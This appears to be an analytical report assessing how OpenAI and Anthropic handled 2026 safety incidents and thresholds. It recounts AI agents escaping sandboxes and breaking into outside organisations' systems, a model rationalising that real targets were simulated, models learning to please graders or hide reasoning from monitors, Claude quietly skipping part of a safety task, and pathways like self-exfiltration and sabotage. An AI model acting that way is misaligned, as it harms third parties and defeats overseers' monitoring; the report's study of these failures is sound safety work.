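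OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. The company had used it on many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests, so the agents with the fewest restrictions were among the least closely watched. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That alert might not have prevented the breach, because when responders received an alert on 27 June, they understood where it came from and let the test continue.

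### OpenAI's admission and its plan

The two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. In the technical report, OpenAI says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says they "should" have, and adds that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

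The plan of action has four parts:

- **Containment.** OpenAI is isolating research systems more strictly from the internet and from one another, and using its own models to look for weaknesses in them.
- **Monitoring.** It requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.
- **Alignment.** It is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.
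- **Incident response.** It is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run.

On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. A new rule addresses this by requiring responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

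OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI was responding partly to the incident and partly to its conclusion by then that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. It also said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities.

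### A second escape in September

On 20 September, less than a month after the new arrangements began, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, well past the half hour allowed by the August rule.

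According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety case for the run had relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. The Nimrod safety case had also relied on a mistaken assumption, but OpenAI discovered its mistake before anyone was hurt. It stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

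OpenAI described its current practice on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release. During research, OpenAI has teams of its own models try to break out of the sandboxes. If a research model reaches the internet, OpenAI's system automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff. A tool called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Employees can flag incidents for possible public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about disclosure.

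All this comes from OpenAI's own description. California sued OpenAI that same month, alleging that agents had escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents.

### Reactive reforms and the four tests

Most of the reforms are reactive, because OpenAI adopted them after its agents had harmed another company. Several also add to the list of known dangers. For example, the planned escalation rules cover unauthorised coordination between agents, much as refineries began to count overfilled towers after Texas City. These rules are a worthwhile improvement, since OpenAI was short of such procedures in June, but they will help less with a new kind of incident than with a repeat of this one.

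Two parts of the programme could go further. If OpenAI regularly carries out alignment audits that look for faults outside the existing tests, they would be a search for unlisted hazards. Having models attack the sandboxes continuously may expose weaknesses before an agent in training finds them.

OpenAI's record on **looking beyond its list** is mixed. The team in May noticed an unlisted hazard, but OpenAI has not shown that anyone investigated it properly before the attack. The company did better with another research model, which had solved a famous problem in geometry. It limited that model's use and watched it from the start. OpenAI wrote in July that staff had seen unwanted behaviour that its tests had not captured. They paused access, designed new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. OpenAI was therefore already capable of proactive behaviour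 that summer but did not extend it to the tests that needed it most, a mixture that Hudson's footprint describes better than a single stage would.

OpenAI did not meet the criterion of **acting before a rule required it** in the period before the attack. No rule prevented it from stopping the test on 27 June or keeping it closed after 6 July, but it did neither. It did meet the criterion with its September pause. The August rule required staff to pause only the relevant activity, but OpenAI went on to suspend work on all its most capable models until 1 October.

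OpenAI's clearest failure was not responding to weak signals. It is fair to make some allowance for hindsight when judging its response in May, when there were few notes and no one had yet seen agents attack collectively. That allowance is harder to make for 5 July, because agents had by then taken control of a server and the signal was no longer weak. The company then responded to the damage without understanding its cause.

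The July outage also gave OpenAI a chance to **learn without first being harmed**, in the sense that no outsider had yet suffered. OpenAI learned how the agents had taken over the server but not why they were cooperating, so it failed this test too. In September it learned from an escape that caused no reported damage, disclosed that its own shutdown system had failed, and accepted the delay. It passed the test that time, although the Hugging Face attack was only two months old and OpenAI was under close scrutiny. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

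## Anthropic's search of its own records in summer 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI told the public that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed.

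### Four incidents and their common cause

Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day, when signs of internet access turned up. By the end of the second day, it had found three incidents across six runs. On 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests.

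The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about how the test environment was set up. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look. In at least two of the incidents, Claude could not reach its fictional target, so it searched more widely and found a real one. Impossible tasks had similarly led OpenAI's agents to leave their sandbox.

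A fourth incident, from January, emerged in August while staff were collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. AI agents had done much of the July search and had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company whose website shared the fictional target's name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on |
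| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the public library of Python software, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's systems | Argued itself back to the view that everything was simulated |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
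| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered them for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. According to the assessment Anthropic published in September, the wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

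That is fairly reassuring, though Claude was checking the work of other Claude models. In the same assessment, Anthropic reports that one type of monitor it was testing would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated.

### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. In September it withdrew much of this explanation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

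The evidence against the July explanation comes mainly from experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript after editing what it could see. Clearer hints that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

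The July explanation had been more comfortable for Anthropic, which had listed it among the ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. A company concerned only with its reputation could have left it unchanged. Anthropic also admitted that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release audits.

### Whether the search was proactive

Anthropic calls its July search "a proactive review", and there is a good case for the description. After another company had an accident, Anthropic asked within two days whether the same could have happened to it. Nobody had complained, and the organisations it had harmed did not know, so it could probably have kept quiet for a long time. It also published before its investigation was complete and encouraged other developers to search their records.

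The law gave Anthropic little reason to search its transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company must report an incident only once it knows about it. Reporting laws can therefore discourage a search, because a developer that never reads its transcripts has nothing to report. Anthropic searched anyway, and after finding that its first search had missed something, it searched about 3,400 times as many transcripts.

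The case against is about timing. The January incident went unnoticed for roughly seven months. News from a rival prompted the search, and without it the tests would presumably have continued. Anthropic found the first three incidents in two days, so cost can't explain why nobody had looked before, though The Next Web's point that such incidents are expensive to find is fair for the scan of 481 million transcripts. Anthropic already had a record of the attacks, including passages in which Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but nobody had followed it up. Hudson's calculative organisations likewise produce graphs and statistics without following them up.

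Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide campaign that began in April, when managers judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. But the campaign overlooked tests, especially outside companies' tests. Most of the effort went into protecting Anthropic's own systems from attack, whereas in these incidents the models endangered others.

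The search is therefore better evidence of proactive behaviour than Anthropic's conduct in the months before it. Learning from another company's accident is better than waiting for one's own to become known, though Anthropic's had already happened. A proactive company would also have checked the connection before running the tests and had somebody read at least the strangest transcripts as they came in.

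The repairs address the known fault in some detail. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now commit to verifying that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation and that the exercise can be solved. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

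### How the August risk report argues

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, while the investigation was still going on. The 186-page report covers events up to 15 July and deals with three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. For each, Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they behave and what safeguards apply, and gives an overall rating in words.

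The part on misalignment is the most formal. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

1. doing safety research badly on purpose, across many tasks;
2. sabotaging particular pieces of safety research;
3. planting flaws in code that a future misaligned model could use;
4. poisoning the data that will train future models;
5. copying itself out of the company and operating independently;
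6. running inside the company without authorisation;
7. undermining research at other large AI developers;
8. undermining decisions within major governments.

Anthropic then divides the risk from these pathways into three parts. One comes from misalignment that it already knows about. Another comes from unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and the last from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. For each part,

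risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

To use invented figures, if a type of misalignment had a 1 per cent chance of occurring and would cause $10 billion of damage without safeguards, and safeguards would prevent four-fifths of that damage, the expected damage would be 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.2, or $20 million. Anthropic argues mostly in words rather than numbers, and Mowshowitz notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions.

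This calculation does not cover misalignment that somebody causes deliberately, or harm by a route other than the eight. Anthropic's seventh claim, that its threat modelling is sufficient, is meant to address the second gap. The argument for that claim is essentially that staff thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with these routes.

### Safety against the dangers on the list

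Mowshowitz rejects the sufficiency claim with an idea from machine learning. Developers judge a model on a held-out test set, examples kept back from training, because good results on examples the model has already seen are weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. He argues that the same applies to Anthropic's list of dangers. Anthropic chose eight, thought about how to handle each one, and concluded that it could, but he thinks this would be strong evidence only if it had built its defences without those eight in mind.

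Suppose Larkfield lists eight dangers and designs a safeguard for each. If all eight safeguards work, Larkfield has learned almost nothing about a ninth danger. It would learn more by building general safeguards first, then testing them against eight dangers that a stranger chose at random, but eight is a small sample. Safeguards that fail against three in every ten dangers would still have about a 6 per cent chance (0.7 to the power of 8) of passing all eight tests.

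The incidents of that summer partly support the objection. A model that attacks an unrelated company to finish an exercise does not clearly fit any of the eight pathways. Mowshowitz similarly notes that OpenAI's agents did most of their damage incidentally, whereas Anthropic's threat model concerns intentional harm. The report also has no separate chapter on cyberattacks, although *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary, calls them the biggest single cause of changes in the report.

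Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of these incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. It did so even though it could argue that its own report is about catastrophes and that none of the incidents was one. In the report, Anthropic adds that its arguments probably still support "very low". Its managers treated events that the list did not cover as evidence about the company's overall risk, and gave them more weight than they had in the formal argument. One would hope for this from people who use a framework without depending on it, but it also suggests that the managers did not fully believe the sufficiency claim.

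There are still good reasons to list the pathways. In a pilot report on an earlier model, Anthropic (2025) found that general evidence about the model was strongly reassuring about pathways that would require it to work reliably for a long time without detection, but less so about others. Anthropic therefore had to examine each important pathway separately. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team wrote a couple of pages of argument for each of nine pathways. Earlier exercises had concerned hypothetical future models. Working on a real one revealed practical constraints, because the team had to find out how the company's security systems worked.

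Anthropic also intended the pilot to expose gaps in its existing safety strategy. Explaining why a model could not copy itself off the company's systems requires asking who can access the weights and which logs would show it, whereas stating generally that the model seems well behaved does not. Asking may reveal that one of the logs doesn't exist.

The list was never presented as complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, concentrated on a few "particularly salient" risks and had a section for other pathways. Listing risks is a good way to find holes in known defences. The problem is that the seventh claim also treats the list as evidence that any risk outside it is small.

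The same limit affects Anthropic's monitoring. Automated monitors read a sample of what Anthropic's models do inside the company, looking for deception, sabotage, weakened security, attempts to avoid oversight and anything that contributes to the eight pathways. Mowshowitz would add a category for anything the monitor cannot interpret, and would also check some of the activity that Anthropic now skips because it looks harmless. Both changes seem to need few resources, and they would let monitors flag events that nobody had anticipated.

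The share of traffic sampled would still matter. According to the security commentary, Anthropic sampled only 0.2 per cent of the category of traffic in which the cybersecurity incidents happened.

### The problems Anthropic disclosed

The most serious failure in the report concerns the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors vetted these people, often not well enough to stop even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the models for weaknesses.

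The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught, so the usual review could not have revealed the problem. It is unclear how staff found it. The gap closed in the same month that an outsider told Anthropic about a separate breach on the same platforms, in which contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Investigating that breach may have led staff to the filter problem.

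Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not increase the real danger. It still raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had not covered the contractor platforms.

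How the other problems came to light says something about the company's ability to notice trouble:

| Problem | Extent | How Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors used an unauthorised key | Access stayed open for several weeks, including about two for the powerful Mythos Preview | A tip from outside |
| Agents worked on a sensitive computing cluster without monitoring or permission checks | One episode | An agent deleted a large number of other jobs |
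| Training exposed models' private reasoning to the system that graded them | From 0.2 to 5.1 per cent of training episodes, depending on the model | Repeated internal analysis, after staff had thought the problem almost solved |
| Training data included records of a model pretending to share its developers' aims | Probably every released model with knowledge later than December 2024 | Staff were looking into odd behaviour by a recent model |
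| Claude quietly avoided part of a safety research task | Three days | A researcher read its notebook |

The exposed reasoning matters because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide it, and Anthropic's monitors depend on reading it. Anthropic believes the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. Mowshowitz observes that the company's mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a great deal of activity before anyone notices them. Anthropic seems to agree, at least about the filters, since it wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown faults of the same kind exist.

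Before publication, Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal messages and documents to check the draft for omissions. The model wrote a critique in 24 minutes, which Anthropic published. It called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", objected that the company had entirely blacked out an important incident, and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, but few companies publish such criticism alongside the document it criticises.

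### Applying the four tests

Anthropic partly passes the test of looking beyond its list. It searched hundreds of millions of records for cyberattacks its own models might have carried out during a test, which were not among the report's pathways. But OpenAI had just shown what to look for. A search for internet access will find another escape, but it is less likely to find a new kind of failure.

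Anthropic more clearly passes the test of acting before a rule requires it. No threshold in its policy required the search, the halt to testing or the higher rating. Staff also found that a faulty dataset was training the model that became Mythos 5 to misbehave. Correcting the fault largely solved the problem, but they still restarted training from an earlier point.

Anthropic responded unevenly to warning signs, catching weak ones where its researchers were already looking closely. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. They took this as a sign that it was learning to please its graders and discarded three days of training, which is a good example of chronic unease. But much stronger signals went unread in the transcripts of test runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours in an environment run by another company.

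In the four incidents, Anthropic learned only after outsiders had lost data and credentials, which counts as a failure to learn before harm occurs. Its response to the filter gap counts in its favour, because it found no victim but still reread the conversations, corrected a rating it had already published and told its competitors to check for the same fault.

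## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this judgement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Acting on a forecast is what Hudson's proactive organisations do. But Anthropic had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened, and it is unclear what the declaration required the company to do.

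### What has to double

Anthropic worries about research fields in which very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now it assesses only AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers it met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

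- Capabilities overall improve at twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. They must also improve at twice the fastest pace it saw before AI helped much, measured over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up even more.

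Anthropic can either observe the doubling or expect it.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress at the old pace in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Because the threshold compares progress with the fastest past pace, it excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose Larkfield's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. As good ideas become harder to find, the pace would fall to 5 points without AI, but AI tools keep it at 10. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 to make clear that this would not count, because AI might only go on offsetting the slowdown. It conceded that the threshold, which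 is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

A company's researchers can become far more productive without its models improving much faster. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic's own numbers illustrate her argument. If computing power keeps growing threefold a year, 81-fold progress in a year requires methods to become 27 times as efficient (3 × 27 = 81). At the old rate, that gain would have taken three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). AI that helps only with methods must therefore triple their rate of improvement to double the overall pace of progress.

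Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra gives a range of roughly four to nine times at the start of the acceleration. The multiple may now have to be about ten, since researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

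Anthropic's staff do report gains of this size. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain. Even so, Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

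On that argument, a threshold defined by productivity would already have been met. Anthropic had ruled out this definition in April. In a note reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, it acknowledged that readers could have taken its earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and said it meant doubling the rate of progress. The clarification makes sense, because the danger comes from capabilities that outrun safeguards. But the April and July revisions both excluded interpretations under which Anthropic might have met the threshold sooner, and Anthropic made them while its research was speeding up. That makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether they clarified the threshold or loosened it.

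### The August estimate

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, in which it counted missing answers as no, and had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR asked for more leading indicators, measurements that change early enough to give warning.

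Anthropic used leading indicators in August. In the public version of that month's risk report, it wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

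In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

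These positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because 1.97 is so close to 2. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year before AI helped and by 19.7 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.97. If the old pace was really 9.8 points, a difference of 2 per cent, the ratio is 2.01 and the verdict changes.

The table below gives the chance that the true figure is 2 or more, assuming errors follow a bell curve. The last column uses an invented estimate of 1.85 to represent Anthropic's suspicion that its figure was too high.

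| Typical error (standard deviation) | Chance if the best estimate is 1.97 | Chance if the best estimate is 1.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 16% | Almost none |
| 0.1 | 38% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 31% |

METR's later analysis of benchmark scores produced an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the bottom row is probably the most realistic. Someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 31 or 46 per cent thinks it less likely than not, but can still reasonably call it plausible.

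With errors this large, an estimate of "less than two" is weak evidence that a company is safely below the threshold. If the typical error is 0.3, Anthropic would need an estimate of about 1.5 to be 95 per cent sure that the true figure was under 2. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to provide such a margin. Anthropic says in its policy that an earlier or easier threshold for automated research "may be sensible" but doesn't set one.

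Measurement was also becoming harder. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident than in earlier risk reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' research abilities were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

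### What METR found in the autumn

METR's review was part of a larger study. From 12 August to 29 October, a small team examined Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, its training metrics and its staffing data. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though speedups of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher told them that hiring was probably the biggest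 of these.

The public part of the evidence is a combined index of many benchmarks, on which progress after October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user refitted the published chart to allow for a one-off jump when the first Mythos model arrived, which reduced the figure to 1.63. METR thinks the newest internal models make a lasting change more likely than a jump alone, though a jump and a lasting change can occur together.

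Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That may be right, but METR's baseline differs slightly from the policy's. METR compared the recent pace with an average over about 19 months, whereas the policy requires a doubling of the fastest sustained pace. For example, if the average was 10 points a year and the fastest sustained pace was 11, a new pace of 20 would be twice the average but only about 1.8 times the fastest pace. The difference could matter because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 included a relatively slow stretch.

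Outsiders can't settle the question. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. This reason is plausible, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would make its risks harder to manage. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR acknowledged.

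### Why a measured trend gives late warning

A benchmark trend is a lagging indicator, meaning it changes only after the thing it measures has changed. Researchers have to find an improvement, train a model that uses it, and then test the model. They also need results from several models to identify a new trend, because a single high score could be luck or a one-off jump.

Suppose the pace of research at Larkfield doubles on 1 January, from 10 points a year to 20. Improvements take three months to reach a finished model, and staff measure progress over the previous 12 months. On 1 July, that period contains nine months at the old pace and three at the new one. The total gain is 7.5 + 5 = 12.5 points, only 1.25 times the old annual gain. The ratio reaches 2 on 1 April of the following year, 15 months after the pace doubled. If faster research has meanwhile sped up research further, Larkfield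 is by then well past the threshold.

A shorter measuring period would give earlier warning but more false alarms, because each model's score is uncertain. Over three months, the doubling adds only 2.5 points to the gain Larkfield would have made anyway, and errors in one or two scores could hide a difference of that size or create a false one.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 show a similar delay. A leading indicator already implied 1.97 in mid-July. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the benchmark estimate in a public document was at least 1.5 in late September and later rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when further internal models were added. The comparison is rough because the indicators measure different things, but someone watching only the benchmarks would have become concerned months later than someone who could see the private data.

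The words "or expect" in the policy therefore allow Anthropic to act on a forecast while the measured trend still lags.

### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic made its changing judgement public in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared the successive versions:

- **26 October.** Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred".
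- **2 November.** It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **10 November.** It announced that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 one day before the last version, and wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the expected pace of research, but they show how much the determination depends on the forecast. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its study, but Anthropic would not let it share them.

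### An early declaration or a late one

The case for calling this proactive is fairly good. No benchmark result forced Anthropic to act, and it could have waited for a clearer trend. It chose a less comfortable reading of the evidence than the one in its own system card. It had also responded well to a weak signal by asking outsiders to check an estimate it would have preferred to be lower. It gave METR access to sensitive records and let it review the section on automated research, which the policy would not have required before the threshold was crossed. METR began work two days before the August risk report came out, when Anthropic's private estimate was already close to the threshold.

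The timing weakens the case. If METR is right that Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by 15 July, the declaration came up to four months late, even though it was based on a forecast. When Anthropic published the August risk report, the policy already allowed it to count an expected doubling. Its central estimate was just below two, and staff were heavily using a stronger unreleased model to write software and generate training data, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes. These facts gave Anthropic some reason to expect a crossing soon. It instead said publicly that the factor was still below two, perhaps because it thought its estimate was too high.

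Investors can sue a company that leaves important risks out of its prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to prefer an early declaration there. The declaration is therefore weaker evidence of the company's safety culture than an announcement to staff or regulators would have been, though this doesn't make the forecast wrong.

Anthropic admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration. Few companies volunteer such failures, and using forecasts is a sensible remedy. But Anthropic's methods had already failed once at the task it now asks others to trust them with, and nobody outside the company can check whether its forecasts are better.

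### What the declaration required

Reaching this threshold has required much less of Anthropic since the company dropped its promise to pause. GovAI explains that Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. These include ambitious security research and the planned logs of AI development. Anthropic was already working on the goals, and it had met the jailbreak goal in October.

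The stricter duties apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and has important redactions, an outsider with access to the full text must review it. But Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming any model that had met it. On a literal reading, that declaration may not have triggered the review requirement.

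Another clause covers models not yet developed. If Anthropic will "imminently develop" a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development as needed until it can. OpenAI and Google are so close behind that Anthropic could easily say it lacks such evidence. A parallel commitment applies only if all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments of their own. Anthropic recommends that all developers at this threshold protect their models even against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, but it does not promise to do so if others do not.

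In the 10 November filing, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It said further reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

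## Safeguards and delays adopted without a confirmed threshold crossing

Developers have several times acted before anyone had shown that a particular model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so with its November forecast about automated research, and in other cases a company added safeguards or held a model back. These actions are the best candidates for proactive behaviour, but they are evidence of it only if the developer's own framework did not already require them. The evidence is stronger if the company gave something up by acting and someone outside it can confirm what it did.

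### Precautionary ratings for biology in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of its third safety level, which it had never applied to a model before. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. It could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help. In one trial in the model's system card, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

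Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Applying the stricter safeguards was therefore compliance and fails the test of acting before a rule required it. Anthropic's staff had shown foresight earlier, when they anticipated ambiguous results and put the burden of proof on the company. They also had to build the filters well before they knew which model would need them, and they published a prototype in early 2025.

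In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the filters accounted for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. Anyone can check that Claude refuses dangerous questions about biology, but outsiders could not check whether the filters covered everybody. For eleven months, they did not cover the contractors who rated the models' answers.

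OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software for its user. It treated the product as having High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month earlier, it had warned that it expected its upcoming models to reach that level.

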